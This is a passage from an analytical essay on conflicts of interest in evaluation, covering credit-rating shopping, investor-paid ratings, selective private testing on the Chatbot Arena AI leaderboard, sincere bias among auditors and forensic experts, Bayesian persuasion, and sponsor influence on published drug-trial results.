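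Efing and Hau found that an issuer with one standard deviation more business with the rating agency got ratings that implied 41% less extra interest than the average deal. The advantage was larger for deals with many tranches and for those issued from 2004 to 2006, as the theory of booms and complexity predicts. They controlled for late payments on the underlying loans, for reserves and guarantees, and for fixed differences between issuers.

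The study's data do not show why an issuer gave more business to one agency than to another. A bank whose deals look unusually good under S&P's method will take more of them to S&P, so the same pattern would appear even if S&P did the bank no favours. The study is also less informative about the American mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, because 620 of its 672 deals were European. An internal S&P memorandum from 2004 makes favouritism more plausible. According to the US Justice Department's lawsuit against the agency, it said that the managers in charge of client relationships should be consulted about rating criteria.

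### Ratings that investors pay for

Having investors pay for ratings, as they once did, would avoid any distortion caused by issuers' money, but ratings are easy to copy. Suppose a rating costs $100,000 to produce and is worth $2,000 to each of 200 investors. Its total value is four times its cost, but if more than 150 of the investors get it from a friend, the agency loses money. The economist Lawrence White has pointed out that agencies switched to charging issuers around the time cheap photocopying spread.

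Investors also have a stake in ratings. A downgrade lowers a bond's price, which hurts funds that own the bond and helps funds that have bet against it. Some regulated investors want risky bonds to have high ratings, so that they can earn more interest within the rules. In January 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, for misstatements in its application for official recognition. The agency had told the SEC that it didn't know whether its subscribers had bet for or against particular securities, but its staff knew some clients' positions, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018).

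Comparisons of the two payment models have produced mixed results. Efing and Hau cite a study in which Rapid Ratings, whose subscribers pay, was more accurate and quicker to react than Moody's. But Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones with three agencies that charge issuers and found that neither model consistently gave stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate.

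Comparing whole agencies can't isolate the effect of payment, because S&P and Egan-Jones also differ in size, methods and access to companies' private information. Xia (2014) partly avoids this problem in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality…* by following S&P's ratings of the same companies over time. These ratings became more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones began to cover a company. The improvement might have happened anyway, since Egan-Jones may have chosen companies whose risk was about to attract wide attention. Still, the finding suggests that investor-paid ratings can be useful even if they are no better than issuer-paid ratings, because investors can check one against the other and the issuer can't suppress the investor-paid rating.

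### Reforms since 2008

Bolton and colleagues recommend that issuers pay before they learn the rating and that the agency publish every rating it produces. Both measures are needed. Payment in advance removes the agency's reward for a favourable rating, but the issuer could still suppress an unfavourable one if publication were optional. Mandatory publication alone would prevent that, but an agency paid only after proposing a rating would still have a reason to please the issuer.

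In June 2008 the three large agencies reached an agreement with New York's attorney general that partly addressed the problem. They agreed to charge for the initial review of home-loan securities whether or not the bank then hired them, and to disclose which deals they had reviewed. An investor could then see that a bank had consulted an agency without hiring it, but not what the agency had thought of the deal.

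Griffin and colleagues note that before the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a CDO's underwriter could pay a small fee to end its contract with a rating agency and keep an unwelcome rating hidden. They add that the Act called for disclosure of such ratings. Congress also asked the SEC to study whether a third party should assign raters to deals. The SEC reported in December 2012, and issuers kept the right to choose their raters.

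Since 2013 the European Union has required two ratings for structured products. If an issuer consults three honest raters and publishes the two highest ratings, their average is too high by 0.42 standard deviations, half the bias of publishing only the highest. An investor who relies on the lower of the two is right on average. With five raters, however, the average of the two highest ratings is too high by 0.83 standard deviations, and the lower of the two is too high by 0.50. The EU also wants issuers to consider smaller agencies, and agencies such as DBRS Morningstar and Kroll have taken a prominent share of mortgage ratings. More raters may bring new ideas and lower fees, but they also give issuers more ratings to choose from.

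In 2026 the issuer-pays model still dominates. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that shopping leads agencies to inflate their ratings, but argues that ratings would not become accurate if issuers stopped paying. He has a point, because an agency with no reason to please the issuer may also have no reason to work hard, like Prendergast's adviser on a flat fee.

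### Private tests on an AI leaderboard

An evaluated party can also choose a favourable rating from a single evaluator, if it can take the test many times and publish one result. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena, ranked AI models by popular vote. Visitors typed a question, read answers from two unnamed models and chose the better answer. Developers could enter unreleased versions of their models under code names and see how they scored.

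*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reported that Meta tested 27 private versions in the months before releasing its Llama 4 models. A developer could drop low-scoring versions without disclosing their scores. To show how much luck was involved, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model under different names. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between.

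A gap of 17 points is unsurprising if each score has a standard error of about 10. At that level of noise, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high. The versions do differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is real.

LMArena replied that it published a score only for the version a developer released, and that every developer was allowed to test. It compared the paper's simulations to treating a basketball star's shooting record as luck. This is a fair answer to the claim that all of the gain is spurious. Later votes also reduce the bias. If a model is first ranked on 3,000 votes and then collects 27,000 more, an initial excess of 20 points shrinks to 2. A developer still benefits from the bias in the weeks after a release, when the ranking attracts the most attention.

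The reply also holds only if the public gets the version that earned the score. In April 2025 Meta advertised a second-place LMArena ranking for an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick, which was tuned for conversation and differed from the version it released. The released version ranked around 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted LMArena's policy as expected, and changed its rules.

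Singh and colleagues wanted a limit of three private versions per developer and a ban on withdrawing scores. If the versions were equally good, the limit alone would cut the selection bias from about 2 standard errors to 0.85. LMArena declined to publish scores for unreleased models, saying that outsiders could not try them. It was willing to change how often it showed each model to voters. In September 2025 it began selling evaluations to AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks became its customers.

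## Honest evaluators who lean towards whoever hired them

Economic models of auditors and rating agencies mostly assume that an evaluator knows what he ought to report and decides whether to report it. Many psychologists doubt that he makes this decision at all. An auditor who wants to keep a client remembers the client's arguments more easily and finds flaws in the objections more easily, and he ends up believing that the accounts are sound. His report matches his opinion, but he might have formed a different opinion if someone else had hired him.

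### How a sincere opinion goes wrong

Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that a company is sound, then gathers five favourable and five unfavourable pieces of independent evidence, each of which should double the odds in its direction. The evidence cancels out, so he should still put the chance that the company is sound at 50%. If he gives the unfavourable evidence only 80% of its proper weight, those five pieces count as four, and he puts the chance at 67%. With twenty pieces, evenly split, he would put it at 80%. More mixed evidence makes him more confident but no more accurate, even though he ignores none of it and believes everything he writes.

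*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this process "moral seduction", because professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) describes two ways it could happen. People more easily recall arguments they have already made for one side, so an auditor who won a client by explaining how his firm could help it succeed will remember those reasons when he has to judge whether it can survive the year. People also tend to adjust their beliefs to match what they have said in public, to avoid seeing themselves as hypocrites.

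In 2004 Justice Antonin Scalia refused to withdraw from a Supreme Court case involving Vice President Dick Cheney, a friend who had recently flown him to a duck hunt. Scalia scoffed at the idea that a justice could be "bought so cheap", but friendship can influence even a judge who would never take a bribe.

Sincere bias also weakens deterrence. In DeAngelo's account, an auditor tempted to soften a report weighs the value of the client against the risk of exposure. An auditor who thinks the accounts are right never makes this calculation, so a heavier penalty for fraud won't change his report. A penalty for being wrong might change it by leading him to get a second opinion, but only if he suspects he needs one. Disclosing his tie to the client doesn't correct his opinion either, and in the coin-jar experiment disclosure led advisers to exaggerate more.

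### Auditors and company valuations

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman first gave 139 auditors at a Big Four accounting firm five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. They told half the auditors that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second group 21%, a difference of a little over a third of a standard deviation. The first group's own estimates of the correct figures also favored the company more, but that difference was not statistically significant.

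The effect is small and comes from a single sample. But the auditors had no real client to please, and they had good reason to watch for bias. Their firm had recently hired them from Arthur Andersen after Andersen's conviction, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

The second experiment tested whether people could drop a bias when they were paid to. The researchers recruited 112 people through newspapers and campus flyers and put them in groups of four. Each group had a buyer and a seller of a company called E-Settle, and an agent for each. The agents read their client's valuation, commented on it and suggested prices. Then each agent wrote down a valuation that only the experimenter would see. Agents earned an extra $3 if this figure was within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by a panel of eight professors. An agent who had been knowingly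 favoring the client could now earn the bonus by giving an honest estimate.

The table shows the agents' average figures, in millions of dollars, for this experiment and for a third one with another 112 people.

| Agents' figure | Buyers' agents | Sellers' agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: most the buyer should pay (public) | 12.6 | 20.0 | 7.4 |
| Second experiment: least the seller should accept (public) | 9.4 | 16.2 | 6.8 |
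| Second experiment: private valuation | 9.8 | 17.6 | 7.8 |
| Third experiment: most the buyer should pay (public) | 12.2 | 21.4 | 9.2 |
| Third experiment: least the seller should accept (public) | 9.2 | 14.9 | 5.6 |
| Third experiment: private valuation | 11.3 | 16.5 | 5.2 |

The private valuations moved with the public ones. The private gaps between sellers' and buyers' agents were large, at about 1.2 and 1.0 standard deviations. The agents knew that their role had affected them but underestimated how much. In the second experiment, sellers' agents thought their role had raised their private valuation by $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered it by $0.1 million. Together, these estimates account for about $1 million of a gap of nearly $8 million. In the third experiment, 57% of agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only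 25% of agents were that close.

Some agents earned a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a good price, and some hoped that the client would reward them with further business. Agents on the flat fee were biased too, and the form of pay made no significant difference to private valuations. Moore and colleagues conclude that answering to a partisan client affects private beliefs more than money does. The evidence for this is weak, because the experiment had only 56 agents, divided among six groups, and could have detected only a large effect of pay.

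Moore and colleagues acknowledge that some agents may have repeated their public position in private only to look consistent. But doing so could cost them the bonus. The agents also began as advocates, which makes them more like a firm that helps a client sell itself and later audits it than like a firm that only audits.

### Learning about the commission before or after

Another way to distinguish self-deception from lying is to vary when advisers learn which recommendation earns them money. Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo, Marta Serra-Garcia and Roel van Veldhuizen did this in *Bribing the Self* (2020). Some advisers learned of the commission before judging the products and others afterwards, but all knew about it before making a recommendation. Those who learned of it before judging the products were more likely to recommend the one that earned them the commission.

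Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, found the same effect in a simple game. Product A pays the client $2 with a probability of 60%. Product B pays $2 with a probability of either 80% or 40%, each equally likely, so at first the two products are equally good. The adviser then sees one random draw from B. If the draw pays nothing, the chance that B is the better version falls to

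(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 25%.

B then has only a 50% chance of paying $2, so the client should choose A. An adviser who gets a 15-cent commission for recommending B has a conflict of interest.

In the first experiment, 152 advisers learned which product carried the commission before they saw the draw, and 147 learned it afterwards. When the commission and the evidence favoured different products, the advisers who saw the draw first were more likely to recommend the one better for the client. When both favoured the same product, the order made no difference.

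A plain liar would act the same way in both groups, because she has the same two facts when she makes her recommendation and the lie earns her the same 15 cents. The order in which she learns those facts can matter only if it changes how she interprets the evidence. An adviser who already knows about the commission can treat a bad draw from B as bad luck. One who learns about the commission after concluding that A is better has to contradict herself to recommend B. The difference between the groups therefore measures the bias that depends on advisers being able to convince themselves that B is better, while any plain lying appears in both groups.

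The design gives weaker evidence about motive. People pay more attention to what they see first, and an adviser who barely noticed the draw has little reason to turn down the commission. In a later experiment, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia asked advisers what they believed about product B. Advisers who chose to see the commission first, and did see it first, learned less from the draw even when it supported their commission, which suggests inattention. But advisers also learned less from draws that went against their commission than from draws that supported it, which inattention alone doesn't explain.

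### The same case files for two sides

In American courts, each side can hire its own expert to assess how dangerous an offender is. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

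According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts came from 15 states for free training in two standard scoring instruments, and agreed to return and score files for $100 each. A retired lawyer then met them, pretended to work for one side or the other, and talked about the case for 15 minutes. Only four of the 108 experts guessed that the case wasn't real.

One of the instruments, the PCL-R, asks the expert to rate psychopathic traits. Experts working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher than those working for the defence, on a scale where 30 or more is usually taken as a sign of danger. The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations. In 29% of the possible pairs of one expert from each side, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher. Boccaccini says ordinary variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs.

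Allegiance explains only part of the excess. A three-point difference that equals 0.85 standard deviations implies that scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If scores are normally distributed, that much variation would put the prosecution's expert more than six points higher in about 12% of pairs even without allegiance. Adding the three-point shift raises the figure to 27%, close to the observed rate. So a moderate average bias more than doubled the number of these large disagreements, but the experts were also less consistent than the instrument's reputation suggests.

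In real trials, lawyers can choose experts who already lean their way, so a gap between opposing experts doesn't show that being hired changed their opinions. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, point out that only a true experiment can separate the effect of being hired from the effect of this selection. Random assignment made a habitually harsh scorer equally likely to work for either side, so the experts' existing attitudes can't explain a systematic difference between the groups.

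Some experts also refuse to work for one side. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whose requests they would accept in death penalty cases. Of these, 140 would work for either side or the court, 18 would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would work for the prosecution but not the defence. On a nine-point scale of support for the death penalty, the 18 averaged 2.0 and the 140 averaged 3.3. In a real courtroom, the gap between opposing experts probably reflects both this selection and the effect of being hired.

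The forensic experiment is weaker evidence that the experts were sincere. An expert could have deliberately adjusted a score to please the lawyer, who seemed to have many more files to hand out, and unlike Moore and colleagues, the researchers didn't ask for a private score. The lawyer's talk may also have persuaded some experts on its merits. The evidence for sincerity is indirect and comes from experts attributing the bias to groups other than their own. When Murrie and Boccaccini asked who was most prone to it, public employees named private practitioners, and older experts named younger ones.

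### Higher stakes and later studies

People might judge more carefully for rewards larger than 15 cents or $3. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia raised the stakes tenfold and a hundredfold and found no significant change in the effect of seeing the commission first. Only 110 advisers played at the highest stakes, so they could have missed a moderate change. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, found that experienced debaters at international competitions came to believe in the side they were randomly assigned to argue. The effect was smaller than in the laboratory, but it persisted when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger.

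No participant in these experiments faced the threat of a lawsuit or the loss of a licence. Moore and colleagues call the lack of such threats perhaps the most serious limitation of their results. They doubt that threats would exactly offset the pull towards the client, because the client is present while punishment is distant and uncertain. Their argument is reasonable, but their experiments don't test it.

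Attempts to reproduce the forensic result have had mixed success. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, describe one team that shifted people's judgements of a witness with letters from the defence or the prosecution, and another that used the same letters and found no shift. In their own experiment, 159 psychologists and psychology students read an ambiguous child abuse case and were told that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had requested their opinion. Those assigned to the defence rated the allegation's credibility at about 20 out of 100, and those assigned to the alleged victim's lawyer rated it at about 27, a difference that just missed statistical significance. But the evidence participants picked as most important leaned significantly towards whoever had supposedly hired them.

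These participants worked online for a voucher worth €5 or €7 and met no lawyer, so it is unsurprising that the effect was weaker than in the American study. A letter from one side evidently isn't enough to reliably change an expert's conclusion. It still matters if the evidence an expert presents leans towards one side, because a court hears the expert's reasons as well as the conclusion.

### Judging before knowing who pays

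The timing experiments support having evaluators record a judgement before they learn which answer pays. Forming an opinion early isn't enough if the evaluator already knows who the client is. In the first experiment by Moore and colleagues, half of the auditors worked out their own figure before considering the company's, and this made no significant difference to how they leaned.

Letting advisers choose whether to see the evidence before the commission would mostly help those who need it least. When the choice was free, 55% of advisers who said they worked in finance or law, and 45% of a general sample, chose to see the evidence first. When Saccardo and Serra-Garcia charged a third of the commission for one order or the other, 30% paid to see the evidence first and 41% paid to see the commission first. The advisers who preferred to see the evidence first also behaved more honestly in a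 separate task. But among advisers who wanted to see the commission first, those who had to see the evidence first recommended the product that paid the commission less often than those who got their wish. The case for requiring advisers to see the evidence first is therefore stronger than the case for letting them choose.

A court could have a clerk pass the file to the expert without saying which side had asked for an opinion. In the American forensic experiment, this would have removed the only difference between the groups. Just preventing evaluators from meeting the client is less promising. In the third experiment by Moore and colleagues, the private valuations of agents who never met their client leaned by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for those who did. The difference could be due to chance, and even the agents who never met their client knew whether they were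 working for the buyer or the seller.

Auditors who spend weeks in a company's offices can't avoid knowing whose work they are judging, and neither can testers who work inside an AI company or are discussing a job there. An audit firm could still send a disputed accounting question, with the names removed, to someone at the firm who has never dealt with the client.

### Fixed scoring criteria

Fixed criteria leave evaluators less room to favour the side that hired them. The Static-99R, the second instrument in the American forensic experiment, relies mostly on recorded facts such as the offender's age and past convictions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the bias was much greater on the other, more subjective instrument. Some bias remained on the Static-99R, where the prosecution's score exceeded the defence's by more than two standard errors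 in 18% to 20% of pairs.

Experts who have little influence over a score can still choose how to present it. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a study by Caroline Chevalier and colleagues of how experts report Static-99R results. Those who usually worked for the prosecution were far more likely to compare offenders with a high-risk group, which makes the same score look more alarming. The study didn't assign experts to sides, so selection may explain part of the pattern. Rules that standardise scoring should also standardise the comparison group.

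Asking evaluators to think harder has worked less well. In the studies that Otzipka and Volbert review, experts leaned just as much after being told to consider evidence on both sides or reading alternative accounts of what had happened. Otzipka and Volbert had half of their own participants use a grid to score each piece of evidence against three competing explanations, but this didn't significantly reduce the lean. Participants still decided which evidence to enter and whether it counted for or against each explanation.

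## When the sponsor decides what is tested and what is published

The sponsor of a report, the person or company that commissions and pays for it, can often choose a test that its product is likely to pass. A laboratory can then run the test carefully and report the result accurately, and the sponsor still gets the favourable result it wants. Hiding the client's name and using fixed scoring rules can protect an evaluator's judgement, but these measures don't help if the test itself favours the product.

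### A test designed to win acceptance

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) calculate how much a sponsor can gain by choosing the test. In their example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant and must honestly report the outcome to the judge. The same numbers can be applied to a product. Suppose everyone, including the sponsor, thinks there is a 30% chance that the product is safe, and a buyer will accept it if she thinks the chance is at least 50%. She knows how the test works, and the sponsor has to publish the result.

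Without a test, she rejects the product. A perfect test would win her acceptance 30% of the time. The sponsor does better with a test that every safe product passes and that an unsafe product passes three times in seven. The chance of a pass is then

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3 + 0.3 = 60%.

Half of the 60% of products that pass are safe, so a pass raises the buyer's estimate from 30% to exactly 50%, and she accepts. If the product fails, she knows it is unsafe. Out of 100 such products, she accepts 60, including 30 unsafe ones, even though she knows the sponsor designed the test to persuade her.

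The test doesn't help her. If she rejected all 100 products without testing them, she would be right about 70. With the test, she is right about 30 of the 60 products she accepts and all 40 that she rejects, which is also 70. Discounting the result, as she might discount an exaggerated report, wouldn't help because she has already drawn the correct conclusion from it.

The sponsor can't make the test any easier, because the decision-maker would then be less than 50% sure that a product that passed was safe, and she would reject it. If she could commit in advance to a higher standard, the sponsor would have to choose a stricter test. The share of products accepted is the initial chance that a product is safe divided by the chance she requires to accept it.

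| Chance of safety the buyer demands | Unsafe products that pass | Products accepted | Decisions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 60% | 70% |
| 60% | 29% | 50% | 80% |
| 75% | 14% | 40% | 90% |
| 90% | 5% | 33% | 97% |

A single buyer may struggle to keep such a commitment, because once she sees the result she has no reason to turn down a product that meets her real standard. A regulator with a published rule can keep one more easily.

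Testing helps the sponsor make a sale only if the buyer would otherwise refuse the product. Suppose the buyer would accept an untested product with a 60% chance of being safe. A perfect test would cut the sponsor's chance of a sale from 100% to 60%, so the sponsor would rather not test. This is a good reason to make testing a condition of sale, as drug regulators do.

Real buyers may not understand the test as well as the buyer in the model does. If a buyer thinks that only one in ten unsafe products passes, a pass raises her estimate of the chance that the product is safe to 81%, when it should be 50%.

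### Trials that industry pays for

Drug trials offer the best evidence on sponsors' influence, because there are thousands of them and most published reports name the funder. The drug and device industry funds six times as many clinical trials as the US federal government, according to Devji and Busse (2017, *Cochrane in CORR*).

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), written for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the industry-sponsored ones would. The estimate for harms was too imprecise to be useful.

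Sloppy research doesn't seem to be the explanation. Reviewers normally check whether a trial assigned patients at random, concealed the assignments in advance, kept track of the patients and reported the outcomes it should have. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between industry-sponsored studies and others on any of these checks. The industry-sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people in the trial from knowing who gets which treatment. They conclude that industry sponsorship causes a bias that the standard checks can't explain.

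A carefully run trial would pass all of those checks even if its question favored the sponsor's product, so we would expect this pattern from the persuasion example. We would also expect it if companies mostly pay for large trials of drugs that already look promising. The studies in the review differ in more than who paid for them, so I have more confidence in the size of the gap than in the claim that sponsorship causes it.

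The evidence from surgery is also less clear. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies, of which five found a link between sponsorship and favourable results and six did not.

### Choosing the question and the comparison

A company can make a trial more likely to succeed by choosing an easy comparison. Suppose a new drug relieves 50% of patients, an older drug 55% and a placebo 35%. A trial against the placebo will show a 15-point advantage, while a trial against the older drug will show a 5-point disadvantage. Both results are accurate, but a doctor choosing between the two drugs needs the trial that compares them.

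*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials, which found that most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. A placebo trial is a proper and natural way to find out whether a drug works at all, but a problem arises when nobody pays for a trial against a competitor's drug.

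Sponsors can also fund research on some causes of a problem and neglect others. The same article describes a study of research projects sponsored by food companies, in which 40% were about lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and 10% were about highly processed food. Even if each project were sound, readers would hear much more about exercise than about processed food.

*Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses 35 intervention studies of milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 funded by industry alone reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19. Sponsors could produce this gap by choosing questions unlikely to yield unfavourable results, or by leaving such results unpublished.

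### Limits on time and information

A short trial can work just like the lax test in the persuasion example. Suppose four in seven unsafe drugs cause visible harm within six weeks and the other three cause it later. Then every safe drug and three in seven unsafe ones will pass a six-week trial.

*Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* reports that six weeks was the most common length among 38 trials that companies submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to win approval for six popular antidepressants. Many patients take these drugs for far longer. Companies have respectable reasons to keep trials short, since long ones cost more and leave depressed patients on a placebo for months. But a six-week trial, however well run, can't show what happens to patients in their second year on a drug.

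Small trials miss rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one user in a thousand, a trial that gives it to 150 people has only a 14% chance of including at least one case.

Evaluators may also see only part of the data. For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, researchers asked the FDA for everything it could release on six antidepressants. The files left out the average improvement in nine trials that had failed to show a significant benefit. The researchers found four of the missing results on a company website. The regulator's disclosure was incomplete even though the companies had been required to submit all their trials.

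### Editing and vetoing the report

A research contract may let the sponsor review a manuscript, ask for changes or block publication. According to Devji and Busse, agreements that constrain academic authors' independence are common. A sponsor with this power can change the wording of a paper without changing any of its figures. Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies were 17% less likely than others to have conclusions that agreed with their results, which matters to doctors who read only the conclusions.

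A sponsor's right to veto publication can change a report even if the sponsor never uses it. An investigator who expects the sponsor to object to a blunt sentence may soften it in the first draft, so a company that has never blocked a paper may still have influenced many. Readers could allow for this if they knew the contract included a veto. But the Cochrane reviewers complain that journals often fail to enforce their own rules on disclosing the sponsor's role, according to TranspariMED (2017), a group that campaigns for open trial results.

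### Results that never appear

Usually nobody can count the trials a company has not disclosed. Antidepressants are an exception because the FDA required companies to register every trial they meant to use in support of an application and to state in advance how they would analyse it. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's assessments of 74 trials of 12 drugs with what journals published about them.

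| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Journal readers saw 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared successful. The FDA considered only 51% of all the trials, published and unpublished, successful. If the journals had reported the 51 published trials as the FDA judged them, 73% would have appeared successful, so the unpublished trials account for about half of the difference.

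The rest came from the 11 trials that failed but were published as successes. In each, the drug had shown no significant benefit on the outcome the company had chosen beforehand, and the article featured a different, favourable result. Nine of the articles left out the original outcome.

The drugs still beat the placebo on average in the FDA's data, by 0.31 standard deviations. In the journals the figure was 0.41, about a third higher. A doctor who had read every published article would have overestimated how well the drugs worked.

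Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Their comparison is therefore strong evidence that the published record was distorted, but weaker evidence that sponsors alone distorted it. Editors' preference for positive findings is a less likely explanation for the switched outcomes, because whoever wrote those articles made the switch.

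*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* adds 31 trials of newer drugs to the same 74. Of the 15 articles that honestly reported the planned outcome, five had abstracts that still concluded the treatment was effective. The problem extends well beyond depression. *Reporting bias in medical research* collects examples from 40 medical conditions.

### Registering trials in advance

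If a sponsor must publicly register each trial and name its main outcome before the trial starts, outsiders can notice when the results never appear or the outcome changes. The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but sponsors were slow to use it. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its members would publish only trials registered in advance, and registrations rose 73% in five months of 2005. A 2007 US law required sponsors to register many trials and post basic results.

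*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the earlier comparison for four antidepressants approved from 2008 to 2013. Journals had reported 47% of the unsuccessful trials accurately, up from a slightly revised 11% for the older drugs. The exaggeration in the drugs' average benefit had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations, and it vanished when the researchers counted only the doses the FDA had clearly approved.

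The drugs differed widely around that average. The researchers found no reporting bias for the two approved in 2013. The FDA had seven trials of vilazodone, which it approved in 2011. Five had failed, and a doctor searching the journals would have found only the two that succeeded.

Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but they point out that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have produced much of it anyway. Their sample is also small, with only 15 unsuccessful newer trials.

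Registration would not improve the test in the persuasion example, where the sponsor already publishes everything. A company can register an easy comparison and report it faithfully. Registered Reports come closer to solving this, because a journal reviews the question and methods and decides whether to publish before the study begins. More than 300 journals offered Registered Reports by late 2021, though the major medical journals had been slow to adopt them.

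### Deadlines for posting results

Under US law, sponsors generally have a year after a trial ends to post its results. In April 2026 the FDA announced that sponsors had submitted no results for 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered (FDA, 2026). It had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, some of whom had run publicly funded trials, so commercial motives can't explain every missing result. The FDA didn't disclose which years it had examined, as the law firm King & Spalding notes, so the figure can't show whether compliance is improving.

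The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, but the FDA had imposed none in the previous five years, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. By mid-2026, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page listed eight formal notices of noncompliance, the earliest from April 2021, or about one for every 375 trials covered by the reminders. Even if each notice had led to a year of maximum fines, the expected cost of not reporting results would have been roughly $10,000 per trial, which is trivial compared with the sales that a bad result could threaten. The agency sent two more letters in October, as Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

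Compliance can be much better when a regulator has asked for a particular study. RAPS described research published in July 2026 on the studies that the FDA requests when it approves a drug. It found that companies had completed the studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs concerned and had published the great majority of the results.

A European Union law that took effect in 2022 gives sponsors a year to post results for adult trials and six months for trials in children. Health Action International (2026) and 19 other groups wrote to the European Medicines Agency in June about the first 234 trials whose results fell due. Sponsors had reported 116 on time and 20 late, and had not fully reported the other 98. Four of these lacked only a summary for the general public. For the remaining 94, or 40% of all the trials, the scientific results were missing or unusable. In some of the documents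 they uploaded as "results", sponsors stated that nobody had analysed the data.

The European Medicines Agency's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) lists email reminders, closer monitoring by country and public counts of reported trials by the end of the year. It doesn't offer the system the groups had requested for checking the quality of what sponsors upload. National regulators can now penalise sponsors who don't report, according to TranspariMED's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*. Persistent pressure may be enough to make many of them report, since Health Action International credits such pressure from regulators with raising reporting rates in Europe's older registry.

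### The authors' right to publish

A contract can also guarantee investigators the right to publish whatever they find, usually after the sponsor has had time to comment. This removes the sponsor's veto, but the investigators who then decide whether to publish may want to work on the sponsor's next trial. An investigator who sees only the patients at her own hospital also can't report the whole trial unless the sponsor shares the data. A right to publish therefore protects much less without access to the full results, and it is a weaker protection than a duty to publish. There is much less evidence on how often investigators use such rights than there is on registries, where anyone can count the missing results.

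### Good reasons for sponsor control

Sponsors have a fair claim to some control over what is published. A trial document may describe a manufacturing process that rivals would like to copy, and a company that had to disclose it would have less reason to run trials. But a company can redact the process without hiding whether the drug worked. Pink Sheet's *Sponsors Under Fire For Excessive Data Redactions & Deferrals* reported complaints in 2023 that sponsors were removing too much from the EU's trial portal, and some of the documents that Health Action International criticised in 2026 had key outcomes redacted.

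Some details are dangerous to publish. A tester who finds a way to break into a hospital's computers should not publish the instructions before the hospital has fixed the flaw. In 2026, AI developers and their outside testers were arguing about where to set such limits. Delaying publication of the details until a set date solves most of this problem, and the tester can report in the meantime that a serious flaw exists.

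The sponsor may also know the product better than the evaluator does and spot real mistakes in a draft, but correcting them can still bias the report. Suppose a draft contains ten errors, each worth one point on a 100-point score, and five favour the sponsor while five hurt it. The errors cancel out, so the score is correct. If the sponsor points out only the five that hurt it and the evaluator fixes them, the published score will be five points too high. Letting the sponsor comment is still sensible, provided that the evaluator decides what to change and someone with no stake in the result checks the draft for errors that favour the sponsor.

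## Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common pool

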